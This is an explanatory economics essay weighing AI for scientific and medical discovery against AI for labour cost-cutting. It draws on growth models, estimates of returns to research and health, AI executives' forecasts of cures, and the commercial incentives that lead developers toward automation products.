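# Should AI be aimed at scientific and medical discovery rather than cost-cutting?

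## What is the difference between AI for discovery and AI for cost-cutting?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from examples to do work that otherwise takes human judgment, such as reading a scan, translating a letter or writing a computer program. The most widely used kind today is the general-purpose model, which people can put to many unrelated uses. A chemist can use a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude to look for a drug, and a phone company can use the same model to answer complaints. Computers, money and skilled people are limited, so economists, scientists and the heads of AI companies disagree about which uses should get most of them. Some think AI does the most good when it speeds up drug discovery, climate prediction and basic research. Others think its main value is in doing ordinary work more cheaply, or that nobody can separate the two.

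A discovery use of AI finds something nobody knew before, such as a drug, a proof, a material or a better forecast. A cost-cutting use produces an existing good or service with less paid labour. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape a protein folds into, is a clear discovery use because nobody had measured that shape for most proteins.

The call centre is the usual example of AI for cost-cutting. In July 2026 Uber laid off 10 percent of its customer service team in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). British Gas was cutting 1,300 customer service roles the same month, and its chief executive argued that people were moving to digital channels and AI tools (Mangalam, 2026, *Humans actually prefer talking to an AI than a support person*). But only 21 percent of the 275 service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner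 had reduced their human agents because of AI, by 16.7 percent on average (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). The definition of cost-cutting does not require layoffs, because a company that answers twice as many calls with the same staff also uses less paid labour per call.

Economists express the difference through two formulas. A production function relates output to the labour and machines that go into it. A knowledge production function relates new ideas to the people looking for them and the ideas they start from. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write the second one as

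new ideas per year = ω × A × S

where A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the number of scientists and ω is how productive those scientists are. A chatbot that makes a call centre cheaper improves the first formula, and the saving is a one-time step down in cost. A tool that raises ω yields extra ideas every year, and those ideas join A, so the next year's search starts from a larger stock.

Much of the disagreement among growth economists comes from whether they model AI as taking over existing tasks or as producing new ideas. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, looking at existing tasks, estimates that AI will raise GDP by no more than 0.90 percent over ten years. He leaves out faster science because he thinks large advances of that sort are unlikely within the decade. Charles Jones of Stanford, looking at AI that produces ideas, describes a thought experiment in which growth reaches 10 percent a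 year. Jones's more recent work is much more cautious. In a model with Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4 percent above its old path after 20 years, because the tasks that improve slowest, called bottlenecks, limit the gain from speeding up the others.

### Automation, augmentation and new tasks

Another distinction is whether AI takes over a task (automation) or makes the person doing it more productive (augmentation). A technology can also create tasks that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that new tasks always raise the demand for labour and the share of income that goes to workers. Automation lowers that share, and they trace the slow growth of employment over three decades partly to faster displacement and weaker creation of new tasks.

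Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate the point with three imaginary tools that all help keep aircraft or spacecraft in working order. The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn, and the pay of certified mechanics falls because airlines no longer need their training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rarer faults and does their paperwork. The third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so no existing worker loses out. They also describe "expertise-leveling" tools, which let less trained people do what experts used to do, and concede that most real technologies mix several types.

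Automation, augmentation and the creation of new tasks all occur in both discovery and cost-cutting. Uber's chatbots cut costs by automation. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, cuts them by augmentation. Its assistant for engineers reportedly halved the time they need to complete a maintenance report, and the engineers still correct its recommendations. In discovery, AlphaFold augments a biologist who has chosen which protein to study, while other programs already do laboratory analysis without an analyst. Cost-cutting can also create new tasks. Spinning machines made yarn cheaper and gave work to people who designed, installed and maintained machines. In science, Agrawal and colleagues expect the gains from AI to grow with the share of scientists who become expert in using it, which is a new skill.

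Helping workers and helping science are different goals for AI. A drug-design program could help science while putting medicinal chemists out of work.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can sort technologies by their effect on workers. He gives the example of an AI teaching aid, which might make trained teachers more valuable or might let many more people teach. He also points out that universal schooling eliminated the wage premium for being able to read, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers. Sorting uses of AI into discovery and cost-cutting is somewhat easier because it depends on what a use produces, not on how it affects wages years later, but it is still difficult.

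### Hard cases

The difference between AI for discovery and AI for cost-cutting is how the model is used, since the same model can do both. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it has research partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines and has started its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood muscular dystrophies. Drug companies also use Claude for paperwork, which is harder to classify as one or the other.

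After a clinical trial, a company must report the results to regulators in a clinical study report, which can run to 300 pages. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a customer story and so a kind of advertisement, reports that staff writers at the Danish maker of Ozempic averaged 2.3 of these reports a year. It says a system built on Claude cut the time to produce a report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, before human review, and that single users now do documentation that once took whole departments. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that Anthropic's founders cite the same kind of saving, "from months to minutes", when they make the medical case for AI to investors.

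By the definition, this is cost-cutting, since the company gets the same document for fewer paid hours. But patients may also get the drug sooner. Anthropic estimates that each day of delay can cost a drug company up to $15 million in revenue, so ten weeks could be worth as much as $1 billion. However, ten weeks is about 2 percent of the ten years that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives as the average time to design one drug.

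The ten weeks matter only if the report was holding up the rest of the work. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that delays in enrolling patients hold up as many as 80 percent of trials. The deal brings Claude to ICON, a company with about 40,200 staff that runs trials for drug makers. If enrolment is the bottleneck, an office tool that finds patients faster could bring more medicines to market than a better model for designing molecules. It seems fairest to class using AI for trial reports as cost-cutting within a discovery pipeline, and to judge it by how much it shortens that pipeline.

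A program that replaces a research assistant is harder to classify as discovery or cost-cutting. *Claude accelerates protein design*, published by Anthropic, describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files on a chemical compound and a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned finished analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and put the compound's purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. Chemical analysis is an existing service, and here it needed almost no paid labour. Whether the result is discovery depends on what the laboratory does with the saving, as the formula above shows. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and AI makes each of them 25 percent more productive. If it keeps all ten, it produces ideas as fast as 12.5 researchers did before, which is a discovery use. If it lets two go, the remaining eight produce as much as the original ten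 for less money, which is a cost-cutting use.

The third case, a cheap diagnostic tool that reaches people who have no doctor, is a transformative application, a use that makes possible what people could not do before at any reasonable cost. It isn't a scientific discovery, because doctors already know the disease and the test, and it doesn't save labour, because nobody was paying for labour there. Medicine has older examples. Acemoglu and colleagues recount that checking blood oxygen once took a person to draw the blood, a technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result, whereas a medical technician can now do it with a clip-on sensor. The sensor saves labour in a well-staffed hospital, but in a village clinic with no laboratory it provides a test that patients there never had. Counting only AI's discoveries would miss this kind of benefit, which may be very large.

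### Who gains

The argument for aiming AI at discovery depends heavily on the gap between what an investor earns and what society as a whole gains.

A company pays its call-centre agents $50,000 a year each. It installs a chatbot that costs $25 million a year and dismisses 600 agents, which saves $30 million a year. The company gains $5 million on the $25 million it spends, a private return of 20 percent. The private return is what the investor earns from an investment, and the social return is what everyone together gains from it. If the 600 agents immediately find equally productive jobs, the social return is also 20 percent. If they lose a total of $8 million in pay while they look for work, the country is $3 million worse off that year, even though the company still gains $5 million.

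Now a drug laboratory spends $25 million on AI and earns $30 million from what it finds, so its private return is again 20 percent. But patients value their health gains at $40 million more than they paid, and other laboratories save $10 million by building on the published result. That $50 million is the spillover, the part of the social return that goes to people other than the investor. The social return is $55 million on $25 million, or 220 percent. An investor who looks only at the private return has no reason to prefer the laboratory.

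Different numbers would reverse the example's conclusion. A copycat drug that takes sales from an equally good older one earns its maker money but improves almost nobody's health. Call centres in a competitive market pass much of their savings on to customers, which is also a spillover. Companies can also use AI for discovery to make a profit. After Anthropic's stock market debut, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) described curing disease as the company's plan for growth and profit.

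Economists usually measure such gains with total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. The call centre in the example answers the same calls with $95 million of inputs instead of $100 million, so its TFP rises by about 5 percent while 30 percent of its agents lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but raises productivity little. TFP covers only goods and services with a price, so it would include the laboratory's sales but largely leave out the patients' better health.

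### What could be directed, and how far

The direction of innovation means which kinds of technology research effort goes into, as distinct from how much effort there is. For AI, different people control different parts of it:

- Training effort, meaning the data and tasks on which developers train their models. A team can spend a year on protein structures or on customer service calls, although much training improves a general-purpose model at everything. Agrawal and colleagues mention a concern that the standard tests developers use to compare models favour automation, possibly because it is harder to design a test of how well a model helps a person.
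- Computing power, the hours on specialised chips that a company can use for its own science or sell to whoever pays.
- Product development, the engineering that turns a model into something a particular customer can use. Novo Nordisk's report-writing system came from a development team of 11 people.
- Public money, which includes grants, prizes and government purchases. Acemoglu and colleagues propose prize competitions in the style of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and taxes that treat hiring and training people more like buying equipment and software.
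- Adoption by firms. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes much of today's corporate adoption as an effort to do existing tasks faster, cheaper or with fewer people. A firm that buys a general-purpose model decides for itself whether to dismiss agents or to answer more calls.

The proposal to aim AI at discovery has a weak form and a strong form, and people often answer objections to one by defending the other.

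The weak form is to shift some effort toward discovery, for example by giving university laboratories more publicly funded computing time, while firms go on automating as before. Its supporters have to show that the next dollar spent on discovery would return more to society than the next dollar spent on cost-cutting, and that some policy can move that dollar. Spillovers bear directly on the first point. They also meet Gans's requirement that anyone who wants to promote a class of technology first name what the market fails to price.

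Under the strong form, discovery first, developers and governments would put discovery ahead of labour-saving products wherever the two compete for people, chips or money, and would hold the products back if necessary. This requires everything the weak form requires, and also that the two kinds of use be separable in practice. The trial reports are evidence against that, since a rule against document-drafting software would have stopped Novo Nordisk from using it to draft them. Discovery would also have to keep producing benefits after a very large shift of effort, but slow steps such as patient enrolment suggest that the tenth extra billion dollars would achieve less than the first.

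The value of cost-cutting matters far more to the strong form than to the weak one. If chatbots and office tools make most people considerably richer, holding them back would be a costly mistake. Moving some money to laboratories could still be right, as long as an extra dollar did more good there than it would if spent on those tools.

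## What is the case for putting science and medicine first?

The argument for aiming AI at science and medicine has four premises. First, new ideas raise the rate at which an economy grows, while cheaper production raises its output once. Second, new ideas are getting harder to find, which makes a tool for finding them more valuable. Third, research earns society far more than it earns the investor. Fourth, output figures don't measure the value people place on longer, healthier lives. The heads of AI companies also forecast that AI will cure most diseases within about a decade. Many doctors reject that forecast, but the argument can hold without it.

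### Ideas and growth

Economists call a vaccine recipe nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once, whereas a hospital scanner can serve only one patient at a time. In the formula from Agrawal and colleagues, new ideas per year = ω × A × S, each of the S scientists can therefore use the whole stock of ideas, A.

Suppose a country starts with 1,000 ideas and 100 scientists, and ω, the scientists' productivity, is 0.0002. In the first year it finds 0.0002 × 1,000 × 100 = 20 ideas, which adds 2 percent to the stock. If output grows in step with ideas, it also grows by 2 percent a year. If AI makes the scientists 25 percent more productive, ω rises to 0.00025, so the country finds 25 ideas in the first year and grows by 2.5 percent a year. Suppose an identical country uses AI to cut costs instead, and its output rises by 5 percent at once. It then keeps growing at 2 percent a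 year.

The cost-cutting country is ahead for the first ten years. After thirty years, its output is still 5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while the discovery country's is 16 percent higher. The discovery country's total gains since the start don't overtake the cost-cutting country's until year 19. So even if the premise is true, it favours discovery only for people who care about what happens decades from now.

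Scientific ideas and the design of a call-centre chatbot are both nonrival, meaning that any number of users can use them at once. But a better microscope or protein model also helps people find the next idea, which cheaper calls rarely do.

The formula may also overstate what AI can do for research. Agrawal and colleagues split ω into four stages (finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it) and multiply them together, so a tool that made design ten times as productive would make the whole search ten times as productive, however slow the tests were. That is too generous when each stage has to wait for the one before. They also warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold output back for a long time. If a drug takes three years to design and nine to test, even instant design would only cut the total from twelve years to nine, and a laboratory would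 finish a third more drugs.

Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. Thinking work accounts for about a third of GDP. If machines did all of it for free, the other two thirds of the work would remain, and output could rise only to 1.5 times its old level (1 ÷ ⅔).

### Ideas are getting harder to find

The example of the twin countries held ω constant unless AI changed it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested and rejected that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided US productivity growth by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the pay of college-educated men. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year.

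"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) reports that research productivity has fallen both across the US economy and in specific fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields, and on preventing deaths from cancer and heart disease, has become roughly 5 percent less productive each year.

*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that growth can continue even as research productivity falls. But research effort has to keep rising to make up for the decline. If productivity falls 5 percent a year, a country must double its researchers about every 14 years just to keep growing at the same rate. No country can do that for long with people alone, so software that does part of a researcher's work becomes more valuable as ideas get harder to find.

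The same evidence weakens the claim that better research raises the growth rate permanently. Bloom and colleagues show that this claim is equivalent to assuming constant research productivity. If ideas get harder to find, a country that speeds up its research reaches the difficult ideas sooner, and its growth rate drifts back toward its earlier level.

A 5 percent annual fall in research productivity, combined with income growth of 1.8 percent a year, implies that each 1 percent added to the stock of ideas makes the next 1 percent roughly 3 percent harder to find. The table applies that rule to the twin countries, assuming that each adds enough scientists to grow by 2 percent a year without AI. It shows the percentage by which AI raises output.

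| Years after AI arrives | Discovery, if ideas are no harder to find | Discovery, if ideas get harder to find | Cost-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| 50 | 28 | 7 | 5 |

Discovery still overtakes cost-cutting, but after 17 years instead of ten, and its gain never reaches 8 percent. If cost-cutting saved 10 percent instead of 5, discovery would never catch up. But in this example, AI improves research only once. As long as the tools kept improving every year, they could offset the decline, and discovery would again pull further ahead each year. Whether AI gives research a single boost or a continuing one matters more here than the size of the first boost.

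AI could also steer researchers toward smaller ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is easy but pays little, and combining distant ones, which is risky but pays a lot. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first firms become more ambitious. But it helps their rivals too, and a firm that expects a rival to replace its product soon has less reason to take a big risk. Past a certain level of automation, firms in the model turn to incremental work.

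That is a theoretical result, and the evidence that Bazzichi and colleagues review is mixed. In one large set of scientific publications, researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, since basic research on proteins whose structure nobody had known increased.

### What research returns to society

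The most quoted estimate of what research is worth comes from *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, 2022). The benefits of a single invention are hard to trace because rivals copy it, customers gain from it and later inventors build on it. Jones and Summers avoid this problem by using totals for the whole economy, which already include the effects of copying, failed projects and customers taken from competitors.

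Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers ask what would happen if the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed. It would save a year's spending on research and development (R&D), about 2.7 percent of GDP. Every later advance would arrive a year late, so income would be 1.8 percent lower in every future year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the rate at which they mark down future money, that permanent loss is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05 = 36 percent of one year's GDP. The loss is 36 ÷ 2.7 = 13.3 times the saving, so a dollar of R&D returns $13.30 on average.

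The baseline return of $13.30 per dollar assumes that research pays off at once and causes all growth. If the benefits take 6.5 years to arrive, the return falls to $9.60, and if they take twenty years, it falls to $4.90. New ideas often need new machines, and counting their cost lowers the return to between $4.00 and $5.30. But the baseline also includes the cost of medical research while leaving out most of its benefit, because longer lives don't count as output. A cautious allowance for that benefit raises the baseline to $15.80. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure.

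Even the $5 figure is an average over all research, while the case for redirecting AI depends on the return on the next dollar. That return is below the average if researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. Jones and Summers estimate it at between $3.70 and $11.40, depending mostly on how quickly extra research effort becomes less effective. All of these figures are well above the $1 spent, so the case for more research seems strong.

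The case for more science in particular is weaker, because the calculation treats all R&D alike. About 63 percent of US R&D spending goes to developing products and only 17 percent to basic research. A software company's work on a new customer service product can also count as R&D. The $5 figure is therefore a reason to spend more on invention in general, including labour-saving tools. Clancy similarly points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the method can't show whether government research does better or worse than average.

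Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reviewed budget decisions since the Second World War for five US agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They identified large changes in research funding that did not appear to be reactions to the economy and tracked productivity for 15 years after each one. Increases in civilian research funding raised business productivity, most clearly after 8 to 15 years. The results for military research were inconclusive, perhaps because so much of it is secret.

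They estimate the return on civilian public research at 140 to 210 percent a year. A 1 percent increase in the stock of this research raises output by about 0.06 percent, and the stock is worth 3.9 percent of GDP, so an extra dollar in the stock adds about 0.06 ÷ 0.039 = $1.54 of output a year.

The range is wide and has changed between versions, as an earlier abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 percent. Most of the extra money went to NASA, followed by the NIH, so the estimate mainly describes space and medical research done without modern AI. It is good evidence that governments have spent too little on civilian research. Applying it to AI means assuming that a dollar of computing does as much for science as a dollar of grants did, and slow trials and experiments are a reason to doubt that.

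### What longer life is worth

Economists estimate the money value of health from the extra pay people accept for taking risks. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job that raises their yearly chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, one more will die each year, and together they receive $5 million for the risk. Economists call that $5 million the value of a statistical life. It is the total people accept for many small risks, not what one person would accept for certain death.

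In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) valued a life at $6.3 million, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time. They converted this into a value for each year of life, which peaks at more than $350,000 around age 50 and falls by more than half by 80. In 2004 dollars, they estimated that a permanent 1 percent fall in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a cure, if one is possible, about $50 trillion.

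Values this large can justify spending on research that will probably fail. Murphy and Topel consider spending an extra $100 billion on cancer with a one in five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1 percent and a four in five chance of achieving nothing. A 1 percent cut would be worth $500 billion, so the expected gain is 0.2 × $500 billion = $100 billion, which equals the cost. Progress against one disease also makes progress against others worth more, since a person who survives a heart attack may live long enough to need a cancer drug. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in death rates after 1970 raised the value of further progress by about 18 percent.

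Treatments also cost money, and insurance hides the cost from patients. Murphy and Topel warn that a useful invention can leave society worse off if insured patients receive it when it does them little good. Between 1970 and 2000, the total value of longer life far exceeded the extra spending on care, but this was not true for some groups, especially elderly women.

The method also gives more weight to richer people. In Murphy and Topel's model, a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a year of life by more than 1.3 percent. A developer who chose research projects by these figures would favour the diseases of rich countries, even when the same money could save more lives elsewhere.

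The value of a statistical life is a strong argument for using AI to improve health, but only part of that improvement has to come from discovery. A year of life is worth the same whether it comes from a new drug or from getting an old one to more people. Clean water and campaigns against smoking added many years of life, though both depended on earlier research. Software that helps a clinic treat twice as many people for high blood pressure could also be very valuable by this measure.

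### The forecasts of cures

The leaders of AI companies make much larger claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Demis Hassabis said on American television in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so", and he has also suggested that it could cut drug design from years to months or even weeks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects more broadly that by 2035 anyone will be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025.

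All of them have a financial interest in being believed. Agrawal and colleagues think it reasonable to discount the chief executives' claims, because optimism helps them raise money and they may sincerely be too hopeful. Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company. Amodei repeated his forecast in November 2026 in a video that Anthropic made to sell its shares. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Constantin reported. By the end of that month Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

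The 2024 essay made more careful claims than the video. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that the essay set different goals for the four diseases and measured its timeline only from the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer.

The essay also explains why very high intelligence would not solve everything at once. Amodei argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing gains when something else is scarce. In his account, cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed, some questions lack data, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and people's reluctance to change also slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits. This is why he forecast that progress would speed up about tenfold, not a thousandfold. He expects AI to find ways around some of these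 limits over time. For example, clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs work only weakly, and he thinks a drug with a large effect could get through much faster.

Doctors and health researchers mostly object to the timetable. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Eric Topol, a cardiologist quoted in Huffington's *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (2026), said that medicine has no cures for diabetes, Alzheimer's or heart disease, and that there is "no precedent" for new drugs changing that in five or ten years. Topol himself researches AI's use in medicine and, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, calls himself a Hassabis superfan. Catherine Young, a senior fellow at Harvard's school of public health, pointed out that cancer is more than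 200 diseases with different causes, so a single cure is unlikely.

Drug company executives add that AI can't skip development, trials and approval, Shrivastav reported in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. Huffington, whose company Thrive Global sells programmes for changing habits, argues that about 80 percent of chronic disease and early death comes from how people live, and that no drug can change how they live. Her argument goes too far, because drugs such as Ozempic already help people lose weight, although obesity has a great deal to do with how they eat.

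Amodei also lists trials, biology and human behaviour as limits, but the two sides disagree about how far a much more capable AI could get around them. Topol is right that there is no precedent, but Amodei argues that there has never been an AI like this either, so the past is a weaker guide than usual. The ten-year deadline is still very hard to defend. If a drug has to spend several years in trials, the treatments that would end Alzheimer's by 2036 would need to enter trials within the next few years and then reach nearly everyone who needs them.

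In August 2026 Amodei conceded that the fairest complaint about AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. But the case for medical research does not depend on curing cancer. Murphy and Topel estimate that a permanent 1 percent cut in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion to Americans. If AI achieved that, the gain would justify moving a good deal of money and computing power into medicine, though it would not by itself justify holding back office software that might be worth more.

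## Why do developers build labour-saving products instead?

Most of the gains from medical research go to patients and other researchers, so they bring little money to the company that trained the model. Labour-saving products earn money sooner, and buyers can easily see what they are worth.

Wages are the largest budget that AI developers can sell into. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, according to an analyst quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, 20 times as much. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company counted all the work AI models could do, so most of the total is people's pay. The figure is nearly as large as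 the whole US economy, and one investment writer called it nonsense. Anthropic's sales were running at about $80 billion a year in October, or 0.3 percent of the claimed market, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*. But even a tenth of the claimed market would be twice what those businesses spend on software.

Savings from automation also arrive within months. A support manager can count the calls a chatbot handled this quarter and compare its price with last year's payroll, whereas a new drug takes about a decade. Developers have large bills to pay in the meantime. According to Sacra, by November 2026 Anthropic had signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's cash, investments and credit would cover about two years of such bills.

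Anthropic's share price depends on fast growth too. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, estimated that a $2 trillion valuation would require $519 billion of annual revenue within five years. Anthropic was worth about half that valuation at the end of November, so by the same reasoning it needs roughly $250 billion, three times its current sales. A drug that enters trials in 2027 would probably come too late to contribute to that revenue.

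Discoveries are also easy for rivals to use. If researchers use a model to find that blocking a certain protein slows a disease, competitors can design their own molecules against the same protein, because a patent usually covers the drug and not the biological finding. Rivals can copy a chatbot too, but in the meantime its developer gets paid for every request it answers.

Many of the people who most need discoveries can't pay much for them. The economist Amy Finkelstein estimated that drug companies spend about 6 cents more a year on vaccine research for each extra dollar of yearly sales they expect, a result discussed in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*. If patients with a disease can pay only an extra $10 million a year for a vaccine, companies will spend only about $600,000 more a year on research. Climate research has a similar problem. A material that removes carbon dioxide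 from the air helps everyone, including people who paid nothing for it, so few will buy it unless a government puts a price on emissions.

Taxes can make automation look cheaper than it is. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax code taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to replace them. If an employer pays a 25 percent tax on wages and 5 percent on software, a clerk paid $40,000 costs $50,000, and a $45,000 program that does the same work costs $47,250. The firm buys the program, even though the program uses $5,000 more of the economy's resources. The same taxes would lead a laboratory to replace a technician with software, so they favour automation in general rather than business uses over scientific ones.

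The tests that developers use to compare models also favour matching what people already do. A test needs known answers, which are easiest to get from work that people have already done. A computer can check within seconds whether a piece of code runs, but no test can include the right answer for a drug that nobody has discovered. Mathematics is an exception, since a computer can check a new proof. Investors also look at test scores. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's lead of more than ten points on a programming test when assessing how well the company could hold off its rivals, though it gives more weight to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool.

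### A chatbot and a drug-target model

Suppose a developer has $50 million to spend on either a support chatbot or a model that suggests which proteins a drug should act on. The developer values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today.

Twenty companies buy the chatbot. Each saves $10 million a year in pay and gives the developer $3 million of it. The developer spends half of that on computing, so it earns 20 × $1.5 million = $30 million a year. After five years a cheaper rival takes the market.

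Drug companies license ten proteins from the other model and agree to pay the developer 5 percent of the sales of any resulting drug. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, says developing a drug takes twelve years and succeeds 8 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Ten proteins therefore yield 0.8 of a drug on average. If the drug company files its patent at the start, eight of the patent's twenty years remain when the drug goes on sale. If each drug has sales of $1 billion a year, the developer can expect 0.8 × 5 percent × $1 billion = $40 million a year from year 13 to year 20.

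Narasimhan also thinks new AI models could cut development to seven or eight years and that better safety predictions could double the success rate. The last row of the table is based on eight years and a 16 percent success rate.

| Product | Total income ($ million) | Value today ($ million) | Gain or loss after the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | 150 | 114 | +64 |
| Drug-target model | 320 | 68 | +18 |
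| Drug-target model, if rivals take half the sales | 160 | 34 | −16 |
| Drug-target model, if drugs are faster and likelier to succeed | 960 | 254 | +204 |

The drug-target model brings in more than twice as much money as the chatbot, but so late that the developer still prefers the chatbot. Competition turns the drug-target model into a loss. None of these figures includes what patients gain or what the dismissed support staff lose.

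The numbers are invented apart from Narasimhan's, but the last row shows how the preference for chatbots could change. If AI made drug development much faster and more reliable, finding drug targets would become the better business, and the developer would have a reason to move into medicine without any change in policy.

### Buyers, habits and ideology

Acemoglu and colleagues ask why companies sell so few AI tools that make workers more skilled when such tools ought to be profitable. Part of their answer is that managers sometimes want automation even when it is inefficient, because some employees earn more than they could elsewhere. This may be because a successful product depends on what those employees know or because a union bargains for them. Economists call the extra pay a rent.

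If an employee earns $60,000 and a machine can do the same work for $50,000, the firm saves $10,000 by buying the machine. But if the employee could earn only $45,000 in another job, the economy spends $50,000 to free up a worker who would produce $45,000 elsewhere, so it is $5,000 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and that workers' earnings fall as a result. Managers in conflict with a union may also want to depend less on its members.

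Developers then build what these managers ask for, and changing course becomes hard. The leading AI companies already have the skills, sales staff and business models for automation. Start-ups build on these companies' models and often hope to sell to them, so they tend to go the same way. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that past choices make it cheaper to carry on in the same direction. A few companies have a great deal of influence over that direction. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 percent of AI start-ups' revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

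The last part of the diagnosis is a belief, common among AI researchers, that their field's highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that exceeds people at every kind of thinking. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who expect AGI within a few years see little point in a tool that helps an electrician. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close.

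Their evidence that the market neglects these tools is thin. They rely on anecdotes and an "informal assessment", and say that no authoritative estimates exist. The Brookings version of their paper describes market failures that lead to underinvestment, while the abstract of the NBER version says only that these failures "may lead" to it. They also accept that tools for workers might simply be less profitable.

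The diagnosis is about tools for workers, and only some of it applies to discovery. High factory wages don't explain why nobody develops a malaria drug. Path dependence also seems weaker for general-purpose models than for factory robots, because a model that has learned to write software can write the programs a biologist needs. Belief in AGI could lead developers toward medical research or away from it. Amodei and Hassabis justify building very capable AI partly by the diseases it might cure, which draws them toward medicine. But someone who expects a far better model in two years may see little reason to pay for a ten-year trial today.

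### Cancer trials and long waits

There is much better evidence that private companies avoid slow research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) examines cancer drugs, which companies usually have to test by showing that patients live longer. That takes much less time when patients are very ill. A company paid for a three-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not. A company that patented a drug on the first day of an 18-year trial would have two years of protection left at the end, before any extension.

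Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of eligible patients. They found nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, about 10 percent of whom survived five years, and just over 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, about 70 percent of whom survived that long. More than 17,000 trials covered cancers that had come back, but fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

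Those counts don't prove that long waits put companies off. Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, or patients might care more about treatments for deadly ones. So Budish and colleagues looked at cancers where a drug company doesn't have to wait for survival data. Trials for leukaemia and lymphoma routinely use white blood cell counts instead, according to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015). Where companies could use such early signs, cancers with higher survival did not have fewer trials. From 1973 to 2003, survival improved for both the deadlier and the milder types of leukaemia and lymphoma, while among other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest.

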